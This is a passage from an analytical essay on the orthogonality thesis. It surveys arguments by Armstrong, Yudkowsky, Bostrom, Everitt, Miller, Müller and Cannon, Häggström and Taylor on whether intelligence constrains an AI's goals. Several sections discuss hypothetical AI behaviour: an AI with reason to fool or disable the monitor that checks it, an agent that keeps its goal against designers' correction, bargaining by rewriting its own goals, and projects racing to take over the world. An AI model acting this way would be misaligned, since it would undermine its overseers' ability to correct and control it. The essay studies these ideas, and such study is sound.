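The consequence involving a threatened society is hard to believe, but it has the least direct bearing on final goals. A society that makes paperclips under threat has survival as its final goal and paperclips as an instrumental one. Armstrong's working definition blurs this distinction because it attributes a goal to any agent that reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By that definition, the threatened society would have paperclips as a goal, yet it would stop making them if it could disarm whoever was threatening it.

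The same weakness affects one of Armstrong's methods for building AIs with unusual goals. The method combines a human-level AI whose goal is to survive with a simple monitor that erases this AI unless it makes progress towards G. The combined program pursues G, but the AI inside it always has a reason to fool or disable the monitor.

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about what people who deny the orthogonality thesis must believe. Researchers have written down formulas for agents that can reason about and redesign themselves, and these formulas accept any utility function. As of early 2017, the agents needed an absurd amount of computing time, roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about. If a statement of size $n$ takes $2^{2^n}$ steps, size 5 takes about 4 billion steps and size 6 takes about 18 quintillion. Someone who believes that every AI will come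 to value all sapient life has to claim that researchers can make these formulas efficient for that goal but not for the goal of making paperclips.

In comments on Yudkowsky's page, Paul Christiano accepts that agents with unlimited computing power can probably have any goal, but points out that this doesn't establish anything about efficient agents. He suggests several ways in which a goal might make an agent less efficient. In a large mind, internal processes that are good at spreading themselves might multiply unless the mind worked to suppress them, and a mind with undemanding values could devote less effort to this. Useful algorithms might naturally optimize sensory signals, so redirecting them towards the outside world would use up a constant share of the agent's resources. Information about a goal must also reach the parts of the system that act on it, and if only a billionth of an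 agent's storage holds that information, its smaller parts will have to work without access to it.

These would reduce efficiency, so they count mainly against the claim that an agent can pursue any goal as efficiently as any other. Yudkowsky would be satisfied if a paperclip maximizer could think about 95% as efficiently as any other agent. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the gap shrinks towards zero as systems become more sophisticated. He thought even 50% efficiency was only "very likely", and that human values were much more likely than paperclips to be an exception. A small gap could still matter little in practice. In Christiano's toy model, two projects race to take over the world, and their productivity typically varies by a factor of two for unrelated reasons. A project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time.

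### AIs that people could build

*General purpose intelligence* also makes more modest claims about AIs that people could build. For human-level AI, it starts from the range of human motives, which includes those of saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants". If people can build such an AI at all, they can presumably build one with a goal that some human has had, perhaps by copying a particular brain in software. They could then use rewards to push that goal further than any human has taken it.

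For superhuman AI, Armstrong relies partly on an Oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. Suppose a human-level AI with goal G can consult an Oracle. It asks about its options and takes the one that best achieves G, so the two together form a superintelligent AI with goal G. This is the plan-search argument with prediction and scoring in separate machines. It also leaves open where the plans come from, since a human-level AI might never think to ask about the best one.

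Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for AIs that people build. One is convergence, in which every superintelligence people design ends up with one of a small set of goals. The other is incompleteness, in which large categories of goals are impossible to give to an AI. Armstrong thinks convergence very unlikely, because designers who suspected it would do all they could to prevent it. It would also be odd if failed attempts to give AIs particular goals all led to the same few results, when errors might just as easily produce many different ones. Incompleteness is more plausible, and Christiano's worries mostly concern it. Armstrong says the arguments make the thesis more likely for AIs that people could build but don't prove it, and expects that real developers will probably aim for a narrow range of goals.

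### Payment for paperclips

Yudkowsky's thought experiment about aliens who pay for paperclips addresses people who accept the plan-search argument but still feel that there must be something wrong with a mind that wants only paperclips. The paid humans and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would both have to work out how many paperclips a given course of action would produce and how to find one that produces a lot of them. Wanting the paperclips for a different reason doesn't make either problem harder.

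Offering payment for paperclips separates the difficulty of achieving a goal from any difficulty in wanting it. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a goal that nobody could achieve for any sum, which is to make the hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. A hash function turns data into a scrambled number that is practically impossible to control. An AI's failure to achieve this goal would not show whether it could have the goal. But if people could make paperclips for money, and no equally intelligent AI could make them for their own sake, the difficulty would have to be in wanting to make them.

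The comparison is incomplete. Paid workers have a reason to continue even if they don't care about paperclips, because they will still want the money tomorrow. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake will continue only if it still wants them, so Yudkowsky needs a separate argument that such a goal can last.

### Reflective stability

A goal is reflectively stable if an agent that has it and can change its own goals would choose to keep it. In 2003, Bostrom applied to friendliness the reasoning that an agent judges a change of goal by its current goal. Yudkowsky extends this reasoning to other goals. Just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, a paperclip maximizer would refuse to become an agent that promotes the welfare of others, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

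*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this argument holds. Its example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, depending on how the game goes. Because of a bug, the AI can type a command that rewrites its utility function so that every situation is worth 1. Whether it does so depends on how it judges the future.

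Suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a steady utility of 1 per step adds up to 10. The AI expects to average 0.6 per step if it keeps playing. If it rewrites itself, it will stop trying to win and average only 0.1 by its original standard.

| Type of agent | How it judges the future | Playing on | Rewriting itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
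| Ignorant | By its current utility function, without foreseeing that its behaviour will change | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its current utility function, foreseeing that its behaviour will change | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent and could ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone, and Everitt and colleagues prove that an optimal agent of this type makes only harmless changes to itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* had already reached a similar conclusion for an agent that changes itself only when it expects a definite gain. This stability is unwelcome if the designers gave a realistic agent the wrong goal, because it will resist their attempts to correct it.

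*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent can abandon a goal without being instrumentally irrational. The agent will later fail to pursue the goal, but by then it will no longer have that goal, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it has.

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one critic adapts an example in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she knows she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. The critic argues that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and must keep the goal to get one.

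Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what a goal is. If Marian wants the wall to be blue on the second day, an unpainted wall fails by the standard she holds on the first day, and the critic is right. But if her goal is an intention that binds her only while she has it, she can drop it without inconsistency. Another participant suggests that AIs will probably judge the future by their present values, since humans roughly do so and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't. Southan finds this plausible but replies that it is a different argument, because the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to apply to any likely superintelligence, however alien.

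Southan's reply is a problem for the persistence claim, which intelligence alone does not support. The reply does not affect the existence claim, which requires only that some possible agents judge the future by their present goals, as the realistic agent does.

### Goals that don't fit

Armstrong writes that "the Orthogonality thesis, taken literally, is false," because some goals conflict with particular levels of intelligence. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Armstrong imagines an agent that could become a more intelligent being and wants to prove that being's Gödel statement. If the agent does become that being, it will be unable to prove the statement.

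Bostrom gives the case of a mind that wants to be stupid, though Armstrong doubts that such a mind would ever have become intelligent. A goal can also refer to intelligence indirectly, as when an agent wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. Yudkowsky adds goals that dictate how an agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. These cases refute the claim that every goal can go with every level of intelligence, but not the existence claim, which covers only "almost any" goal, because goals about things like paperclips or medicine don't concern the agent's own mind.

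A commenter on Yudkowsky's page worries that excluding some goals could make the thesis empty. Its defenders already exclude circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and a better understanding of intelligence might lead them to exclude more. If "any goal" came to mean "any goal that a powerful agent can have", the thesis would be true by definition. Yudkowsky replies that every argument that relies on the thesis still works if it covers only agents without circular preferences, because a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer would both remain possible. This is a fair answer as long as the exclusions don't keep growing, since having to exclude paperclip maximizers as well would in effect mean giving up the thesis.

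Armstrong also excludes goals so complex that they would cripple any agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to check. Bostrom noted that much smaller goals can overload an unintelligent system. Such a system could perhaps store a pointer to a complex goal, as in Christiano's example of wanting whatever is written in a certain envelope, but it would need the ability to read and understand the contents. These limits refute the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence, especially at the low end, but they don't affect highly intelligent agents with manageable goals.

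The resources needed to store a goal can also lead an agent to simplify it. Suppose one clause of a paperclip maximizer's utility function has a one-in-a-billion chance of ever mattering, and would then be worth a million paperclips. Its expected value is a thousandth of a paperclip. If the agent could turn the memory that holds the clause into one more paperclip, it would serve its goal better by deleting the clause. Miller and colleagues mention a harmless case, in which an agent wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once the agent has settled the question, it can delete the irrelevant half without changing its behaviour. Storage requirements therefore count slightly against the persistence claim but don't refute the existence claim. An agent with the full goal was possible before the deletion, and would have had no reason to delete anything if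 memory had required fewer resources.

### An agent that gains by changing its goal

The main argument of Miller and colleagues is about an agent that changes its goal to influence others. In one of their examples, a paperclip-maximizing AI promises a woman named Alice a reward for cooperating. Her cooperation would yield 100 extra paperclips, and giving her the reward would mean making 10 fewer. Once Alice has cooperated, the AI will have no reason to keep its promise. She foresees this and refuses, so the AI gains no paperclips. But if the AI first rewrites its utility function, where Alice can see it, so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 50 paperclips, it will prefer to give her the reward. Alice then cooperates, and the AI ends up with 90 extra paperclips, so the rewrite was a good decision by its original goal.

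According to Miller and colleagues, an AI will usually make such a change only if three conditions hold. It must expect to do better by its old utility function, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe at least part of its utility function. Such changes can do more than make promises credible. An AI that has to split $100 with someone could give itself an intense dislike of any share below $80, so that the other side settles for $20. A paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips, in the hope that the enemies will make huge numbers of them out of spite.

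A series of changes to an agent's goal can turn it against the goal it started with, even if each change looks like an improvement at the time. Suppose that a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each rewrites itself to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that values thumbtacks and wants no paperclips to exist, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. Peace may let them make enough extra thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of every paperclip under their shared goal, so they agree. The former paperclip maximizer now works to rid the universe of paperclips. To prevent this, it should have made itself unwilling, from the first rewrite onwards, to accept any later change that would be a loss under its original goal.

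These examples refute the persistence claim as a general rule. They also give some reason to doubt the independence claim, because a more intelligent AI would probably understand such bargains better, so its goals would depend partly on its intelligence. They don't refute the existence claim, and Miller and colleagues accept that an AI could have a goal as pointless as maximizing paperclips.

The examples also don't contradict the proof by Everitt and colleagues, which assumes that the agent's surroundings don't respond to changes in its utility function, because Alice does respond to such changes. The chess-playing AI and the AI that bargains with Alice both use their present goals to judge a possible change to their utility function, but only the second could gain from it.

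## Would a very intelligent agent discover what it ought to want?

The AI that bargains with Alice changes its goal only because the change serves the goal it already has. Some philosophers expect intelligence to bring about a more radical change. They think that a mind that understood enough would see that paperclips don't matter and that suffering does, and would stop making paperclips for that reason. Their argument runs as follows:

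1. There are moral facts, which are true whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent will discover these facts.
3. Grasping a moral fact gives an agent a motive to act on it.
4. This motive outweighs any other motive that conflicts with it.
5. So a sufficiently intelligent agent will have morally good goals.

If the premises were necessary truths, the existence claim would be false, because no highly intelligent agent could have a terrible goal. The forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* defends a probabilistic argument, in which intelligence makes true moral beliefs more likely and true moral beliefs make good goals more likely. The post concedes that a paperclip maximizer would still be a possible design. Its argument mainly challenges the independence claim, since it implies that more intelligent agents will usually be more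 moral.

### Who accepts the premises

Moral realists believe there are moral facts. Error theorists think people try to state such facts when they make moral claims, but always fail. Expressivists think someone who calls stealing wrong is expressing an attitude rather than describing anything. Relativists believe there are moral truths but think they vary with the society or the speaker, so a machine would have no single set to discover.

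Moral sceptics deny that anyone can know the moral facts. The philosopher Leonard Dung writes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that such scepticism plays only a minor role in current debates. But even if humans can know moral facts, it doesn't follow that every intelligent agent can.

Philosophers are most evenly divided about motivation. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines motivational internalism as the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily comes with at least a minimal motivation to act on it. Externalists think someone can sincerely judge stealing to be wrong and feel no reluctance to steal. This definition of internalism doesn't support the premise that moral motives always win, because a minimal motivation can easily lose to a stronger one.

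In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers cited by Dung, 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism and 26% towards anti-realism, while 41% favoured internalism and 45% externalism. If these opinions were unrelated, about 27% (0.65 × 0.41) would hold both realism and internalism, as the argument requires. The real share is probably lower, because Dung expects realists to be more likely than others to be externalists. If moral facts are simply part of how the world is, it is puzzling why anyone who knows them must be motivated by them. Expressivists don't face this puzzle, because they think a moral judgement already contains an attitude.

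### Hume's view, and how the thesis could survive without it

Hume thought that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. Suppose two people believe that a water filter would save a stranger's life, but one buys it and the other doesn't. On Hume's view, they act differently because only one of them wants the stranger to live. Believing that it is right to buy the filter wouldn't move someone who has no desire to do what is right. If Hume was correct, a machine could know every moral fact and go on making paperclips. *General purpose intelligence* treats the orthogonality thesis as a narrower claim related to Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, with "intelligence" and "final goals" replacing those more loaded terms.

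Bostrom thinks Hume's view supports the thesis but argues that the thesis doesn't need it. Even if moral beliefs do motivate, an agent could have other desires strong enough to override them, just as a smoker can sincerely believe they ought to stop, feel some pull to stop, and still light another cigarette. A highly intelligent agent might also never acquire the motivating beliefs, or might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires. Or moral facts might move everyone who fully understands them, but understanding them might require a faculty that an agent could lack while still planning flawlessly.

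Bostrom needs only one of these possibilities, but they aren't equally convincing. To plan, an agent needs something that works like a belief to predict the results of its actions and something that works like a desire to rank those results, so the alien constitution is hard to imagine in any detail. Bostrom also doesn't show that an overriding desire would stay overriding at every level of intelligence. A drug addict who became vastly more intelligent might find a way to lose the craving, or might get better at obtaining the drug. But anyone who denies the existence claim has to show that the craving would always disappear, and the moral argument gives no independent reason to think it would.

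Even strict internalism would not ensure that a superintelligence behaves morally. Dung considers amoralists, people who could teach moral philosophy and give excellent ethical advice but who feel no inclination to follow it. Strict internalists usually accept that such people could exist, but deny that they make genuine moral judgements. On this view, amoralists use words like "ought" without meaning them or without having the right concepts. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Strict internalism would imply only that the announcement was not a genuine moral judgement. Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

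An internalist could answer that a machine incapable of sincere moral judgement lacks some knowledge, and so isn't superintelligent in every respect. That may be true, but lacking that knowledge wouldn't make its plans for producing paperclips any worse.

Some who take moral realism seriously also separate knowing what is right from doing it. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares moral truths with theorems, on which a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial would all agree. If moral realism is true, Sekatskaya sees "a decent chance" that humans and AI systems will come to share moral values. But a free agent can break a moral law, unlike a physical one, so recognizing an obligation doesn't force an agent to fulfil it. *Meta-ethics and AI* argues that an AI could form moral intentions, or commitments to act for a moral reason, without the feelings or desires that people associate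 with moral motivation. If that is right, developers might be able to give an AI moral intentions even if internalism is false, but they couldn't rely on its intelligence to produce them.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

No false belief explains why Parfit's man ignores pain on future Tuesdays. He knows that an operation will hurt more on Tuesday, that he will be the one who suffers, and that "Tuesday" is only a name in a conventional calendar.

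Suppose the operation would cause 10 units of pain on Tuesday or 1 unit on Wednesday. On Monday, he gives the pain on Tuesday no weight, so he books the operation for Tuesday. But Parfit specifies that during each Tuesday the man cares in the normal way about what is happening to him, so when Tuesday comes he will want to postpone. If he is good at planning, he will foresee this on Monday and choose a clinic that doesn't allow cancellations. He is then using excellent reasoning about means and ends to arrange ten times as much pain as necessary.

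Someone might object that a man who has to outwit himself every Monday is planning badly. That objection wouldn't apply to a man who doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays even while he feels it. His preferences wouldn't conflict from one day to the next, but they would be just as strange.

Parfit used the case to argue that being rational takes more than acting consistently on one's beliefs and preferences. In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) uses it against Bostrom. He argues that the man would start caring about Tuesdays if he were fully rational, and that an AI millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would similarly conclude that pleasure is worth pursuing and that paperclips are not.

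One commenter replied that the example supports the opposite conclusion. Parfit's case counts against the view it targets only if the man's mistake isn't a lack of knowledge or reasoning power, since otherwise that view could explain the mistake. But if he already knows and reasons as well as anyone, making him more intelligent wouldn't cure him. He may be irrational, but that is no reason to expect a better planner to have different preferences.

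### The intelligent creationist

Many people find the orthogonality thesis obvious because they can easily imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer. Bentham's Bulldog answers that they can just as easily imagine a brilliant creationist, who reasons perfectly about everything except evolution. A few intelligent people are creationists, but we should still expect a superintelligence to work out that evolution is true, because something that reasons well in general will probably reason well about the origin of species. Bentham's Bulldog thinks we should likewise expect it to work out that some things aren't worth doing.

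The comparison between a paperclip maximizer and a superintelligent creationist shows that imagination is a poor guide to what people are likely to build. It is a weaker reason to expect a superintelligence to abandon paperclips. A false belief about evolution, like the belief that 2 + 2 = 5, leads to bad plans. For example, a creationist machine might fail to foresee that bacteria will evolve resistance to a new drug. A paperclip maximizer need not make such mistakes, since it could forecast exactly how much pain a factory would cause and give that pain no weight.

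Bentham's Bulldog also compares moral facts with mathematical ones. The argument is that a machine would probably have to know calculus to take over the world, and a mind that can discover abstract truths about numbers should be able to discover abstract truths about value. A paperclip maximizer has a reason to learn calculus, which helps it design factories, and to learn what people believe about morality, which helps it predict them. But whether those beliefs are true makes no obvious difference to how many paperclips it can make.

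Another commenter doubted that reasoning leads to moral truth from every starting point. The commenter compared the space of beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a coherent set of beliefs. Reasoning moves a thinker towards one of these centres, but nothing marks out the true one. False moral views don't seem to contain contradictions, so an agent that began with very strange values could become perfectly coherent without ever finding the truth. Bentham's Bulldog replied that reasoning not only makes existing beliefs more coherent but can also let someone grasp a truth they had no inkling of before.

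This disagreement is hard to resolve by looking at humans, because they all start with roughly the same instincts. The essay points out that evolution built people to reproduce, but they still reasoned their way to moral conclusions. However, they did so with social instincts that a paperclip maximizer might lack.

Bentham's Bulldog gives the orthogonality thesis roughly even odds and moral realism an 85% chance of being true. Since the argument against the thesis needs realism, even odds imply about a 59% chance that the rest of the argument works if realism is true (0.5 ÷ 0.85). Bentham's Bulldog then tries to raise the 85% to 92.5%, on the ground that nothing would matter if realism were false, so there is a fair chance that people should act as if it were true. That is at best a reason to act on realism, not evidence that it is true, and many anti-realists deny that their view implies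 that nothing matters.

The essay also draws on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that a paperclip maximizer would have to master human moral philosophy to deceive people, yet would never use it to question its own directive. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial, so his position is compatible with the existence claim. He objects to what he calls the practical version of the thesis, which he thinks would stop anyone from seeing education as a way to improve people morally.

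A reply to *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* explains how education could improve people even if knowledge and goals are separate. Most people already want to avoid hurting those around them, so a child who learns that theft causes suffering may stop stealing. A psychopath who learns the same thing may not. A stupid paperclip maximizer could also learn from a clever one, but it might learn how to turn people into paperclips.

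In a summary of his paper, Dung mentions another of Aaronson's observations, that very few great scientists and other intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception. The pattern is some evidence that intelligence and decency go together in people, although many of those scientists also had personal and professional reasons to oppose the regime. It is much weaker evidence about minds that don't begin with human sympathies.

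People seem to expect more intelligent machines to be more moral. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants in total. In two of the pilot studies, participants rated an AI comparable to current models and then read about a breakthrough that rapidly increased either its intelligence or its morality. Those who read about greater intelligence later rated the AI as more moral, but also more dangerous. Across the studies, people inferred that a more intelligent machine would be both better at moral reasoning and more motivated to act morally. This is a reason to be wary of the intuition that a very intelligent agent would act morally, though it doesn't refute any premise of the philosophical argument.

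Myers and Everett acknowledge that, among AI systems now in use, more capable models tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions. They attribute this mostly to expensive safety training, and say that a highly capable model without such training doesn't show the same agreement. If they are right, different choices by developers could make the correlation disappear.

The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to what matters ethically and learning to respond to what matters for forming true beliefs depend on each other, citing evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, it might be hard to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. Dung replies that recognizing moral considerations is still different from caring about them. In his view, undermining the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an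 agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Railton's hypothesis would come close to meeting this requirement if the learning required real concern for others and not just skill at noticing what affects them.

### Kantian versions

Immanuel Kant's ethics offers a way to reach the same conclusion without assuming moral facts independent of reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, Kant objected to theories on which reason only finds the means to an agent's ends, because they make moral obligations conditional on the agent's interests. He also objected to the view of rationalists such as Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz that reason recognizes values that exist independently of it. For Kant, moral requirements come from practical reason itself, so any being that reasons about what to do is already subject to them.

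A 2015 post on Oxford University Press's blog applies the contrast between Hume and Kant to superintelligence. On Kant's view, gaining knowledge should change an agent's desires, and the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge. According to the post, popular debate favors Hume's view, and this is reasonable because superintelligence could emerge from programs for purposes as different as fighting wars, proving theorems and comforting lonely people.

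The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from consistency alone. An agent with any purpose needs freedom and a certain level of well-being in order to act. Gewirth argued that it must therefore claim a right to both and, because it claims this right simply as an agent, grant the same right to every other agent. Myers and Everett note that a 2008 proposal used this principle to argue that AI systems under only mild constraints would converge on certain moral systems.

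The step from needing something to having a right to it is doubtful. A paperclip maximizer can recognize that it needs freedom of action without believing that anyone owes it that freedom. If it claims no right for itself, it can refuse to grant one to others without being inconsistent. Kantians can reply that a being that makes no such claims isn't a full agent, but then their argument no longer covers everything that can plan. A machine that isn't a full agent in their sense could still be very good at making paperclips.

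Kant's ethics can also guide how people design AI. *Kantian deontology for AI* (Sanwoolu, 2025) argues that AI systems lack practical judgement, but that transformer models, the type of neural network behind today's language models, provide a functional equivalent. This would let an AI form maxims, or principles of action, that take account of morally relevant facts. On this argument, people could align an AI within a Kantian framework without making it a moral agent. The argument gives no reason to expect that an AI will become moral just by becoming more rational.

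### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

The claim that intelligent agents can reflect on their goals is also central to *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. Müller and Cannon object that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They argue that neither sense makes it true both that humans could lose control of AI and that an AI could have any goal.

Müller and Cannon think that if "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout, the orthogonality thesis would need substantial new arguments. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was a good way to spend a life, and stop. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine with far greater general intelligence than humans could not do the same.

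Now suppose that "intelligence" means only skill at finding means to a given end. Programs already play the board game Go at a superhuman level, but they threaten nobody because they consider nothing beyond the board. A dangerous version would have to look further and notice that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can widen its view as the general does would stop before considering whether winning at Go is important. They find it arbitrary to suppose that the machine could think that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but not that some things matter more than Go.

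Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal. But a paperclip maximizer would use its present goal to judge any alternative, even preserving ecosystems, so it would keep making paperclips except in unusual cases such as threats and bargains.

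Häggström also distinguishes two senses in which a thought can be accessible to a machine. The machine may be able to consider the thought, or to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider the thought that the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to conclude that the thought is true. Müller and Cannon's list of supposedly inaccessible thoughts includes the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer victories at Go, the machine will reject the claim because it is false. If it means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the machine can accept the claim without changing its behavior, because its only goal is to win at Go.

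Häggström's reply shows that the line isn't arbitrary. The machine can use any thought that helps it choose a plan, including several that Müller and Cannon say it can't have. For example, it would want to know that world domination could make people suffer, because people who suffer may resist. But it has no reason to care about that suffering for its own sake. The comparison with the general fits this account, since the general reconsiders every battle in order to win the war, and the example doesn't require the general to ask whether the war is worth winning.

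Häggström acknowledges a gap in the reply, which assumes that the machine will judge every possible goal by its present one. The machine would give up paperclips if there are moral facts, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and if learning them compels the agent to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He once answered a biologist's version of the objection by saying that a machine that switched to a worthier goal would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He now admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals like the paperclip goal are possible. He is sceptical of the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out, and thinks that it makes catastrophe less likely but still possible.

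Even the Tall Order would not guarantee that humans survive. Häggström cites a passage in *Superintelligence* where Bostrom considers what would follow if the true morality required maximizing pleasure. A moral superintelligence would then have strong reasons to convert all available matter into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so it would convert them too. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which almost all of the accessible universe would be used to maximize pleasure and humans would keep the Milky Way. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome.

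The dilemma therefore doesn't invalidate the risk argument, but it exposes an assumption about the kind of agent involved. Häggström's reply works best for a machine with one clear final goal and nothing else to judge it by. Humans are rarely like that. Someone who gives up a career to look after a parent is usually weighing one thing they care about against another, and needs no new moral fact. An AI with several loosely defined goals could revise them in the same way, whether or not moral realism is true.

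## Does growing intelligence change what an agent wants?

An agent may revise its goals as it becomes more intelligent, even if there are no moral facts for it to discover. People disagree about how much its goals are likely to change, and about whether all agents would end up with the same goals.

Bostrom's graph, on which intelligence and final goals vary freely, suggests that an agent's final goals needn't change as its intelligence grows. The opposite view, which Jessica Taylor calls the diagonality thesis, is that final goals tend to converge as intelligence increases, so that all sufficiently intelligent agents would want much the same thing. Taylor rejects both views and defends an intermediate one, the obliqueness thesis, that growing intelligence tends to change agents' values without making them all converge.

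The obliqueness thesis is also a claim about the structure of minds. People who defend orthogonality usually picture an agent whose beliefs improve as it learns, while its values are separate and stay the same. Taylor expects that much of what guides real agents is partly like a belief and partly like a value. Thinking changes these mixed parts, but the result also depends on where they started. Taylor's very rough guess is that the angle between intelligence and values is 3 degrees, which is almost complete convergence, but Taylor admits that it is unclear what this number measures.

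Most of Taylor's arguments concern which combinations of intelligence and goals are natural or likely, so they bear mainly on the no-extra-cost, independence and persistence claims. Nearly all of them could succeed without refuting the existence claim, which, as Yudkowsky states it, requires only one suitable agent in the space of possible designs.

### Limited agents and tidy preferences

An agent has a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense only if all its preferences are consistent, and making them consistent takes a great deal of computation. Just 20 yes-or-no features give more than a million possible outcomes, and there are far more gambles between those outcomes. An agent that has to act soon will use rules of thumb, which can conflict.

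Suppose a simple agent is choosing a flat. It prefers A to B because A is cheaper, B to C because B is bigger, and C to A because C is quieter. If it starts with A, a landlord can charge it a dollar to swap to C, another to swap to B, and a third to swap back to A. Philosophers call this a money pump. It leaves the agent three dollars poorer and in the flat it started with.

Taylor argues that unintelligent agents will tend to have preferences like these, while highly intelligent ones will notice such losses and make their preferences more consistent. If so, intelligence and preferences are correlated. Taylor thinks this casts some doubt even on the existence claim, because inconsistent preferences limit how intelligent an agent can be. But Yudkowsky already excludes circular preferences from the thesis, which weakens it only slightly.

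The correlation is between intelligence and the form of an agent's preferences, and it tells us much less about their content. The agent choosing a flat can break the circle by reversing any one of its three preferences, and A, B or C will come out on top depending on which it reverses. Consistency therefore requires a change but doesn't determine which flat the agent ends up preferring, which makes this a small example of obliqueness. Requiring consistency also wouldn't change a paperclip maximizer's goal, because its preference for more paperclips over fewer was consistent from the start.

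### Trading beliefs for values

Taylor's next argument starts from a mathematical result about what behaviour can reveal. Suppose an agent doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds it is in. Action A yields a utility of 10 in the first world and 0 in the second, and action B yields 4 in both. A second agent thinks the first world is twice as likely as the second, so its probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, but it cares half as much about anything that happens in the first world.

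| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each world | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| Utility of A in each world | 10 and 0 | 5 and 0 |
| Utility of B in each world | 4 and 4 | 2 and 4 |
| Expected utility of A | 5 | 10/3, or about 3.3 |
| Expected utility of B | 4 | 8/3, or about 2.7 |

Both agents choose A. The same thing works for any number of worlds and actions. Let $P(w)$ be the probability of world $w$, let $U(a,w)$ be the utility of action $a$ in that world, and multiply each world's probability by any positive number $c(w)$ while dividing the utilities there by the same number:

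$$P'(w) = \frac{c(w)\,P(w)}{Z}, \qquad U'(a,w) = \frac{U(a,w)}{c(w)}, \qquad Z = \sum_{w} c(w)\,P(w)$$

When the new agent works out an expected utility, each $c(w)$ cancels:

$$\sum_{w} P'(w)\,U'(a,w) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{w} P(w)\,U(a,w)$$

Since $Z$ is the same for every action, dividing by it can't change how they rank. In the example $Z$ is 1.5, which is why 5 and 4 became about 3.3 and 2.7. The method requires that utilities can depend on which world the agent is in as well as on what it gets there.

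Watching the two agents learn wouldn't help to tell them apart. Suppose both receive evidence that is twice as likely in the second world as in the first. Both switch to B at the same moment. The first agent's probabilities become 1/3 and 2/3, so A is now worth about 3.3 and B is worth 4. The second agent's become 1/2 and 1/2, so A is worth 2.5 and B is worth 3.

An observer who sees only an agent's choices therefore can't work out what it wants without assuming something about what it believes. Sometimes the assumption is easy to defend. If a fair coin decides which world is real, and the agent has watched thousands of tosses, it would be strange for the agent to give one world a probability of 2/3. But the observer is then assuming that the agent learns well, which the choices alone don't establish.

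There can still be a fact about how an agent works inside, even given the mathematics. The factory planner described earlier had one procedure for predicting yields and another for scoring them, and an engineer who inspected it could find both.

Taylor also argues that if beliefs and values are interchangeable in this way, then values probably aren't independent of intelligence, since nobody thinks beliefs are. Taylor regards this as weaker than the argument about untidy preferences, and it does look weak. In the example, the evidence changed both agents' probabilities but not their utilities. We can describe the same behaviour in two ways, but each description still has a part that learning changes and a part that it doesn't. One could even describe a paperclip maximizer and a philanthropist as sharing a single goal and differing only in their beliefs about what achieves it, but they would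 still use the same resources very differently.

### Reasoning that never quite settles

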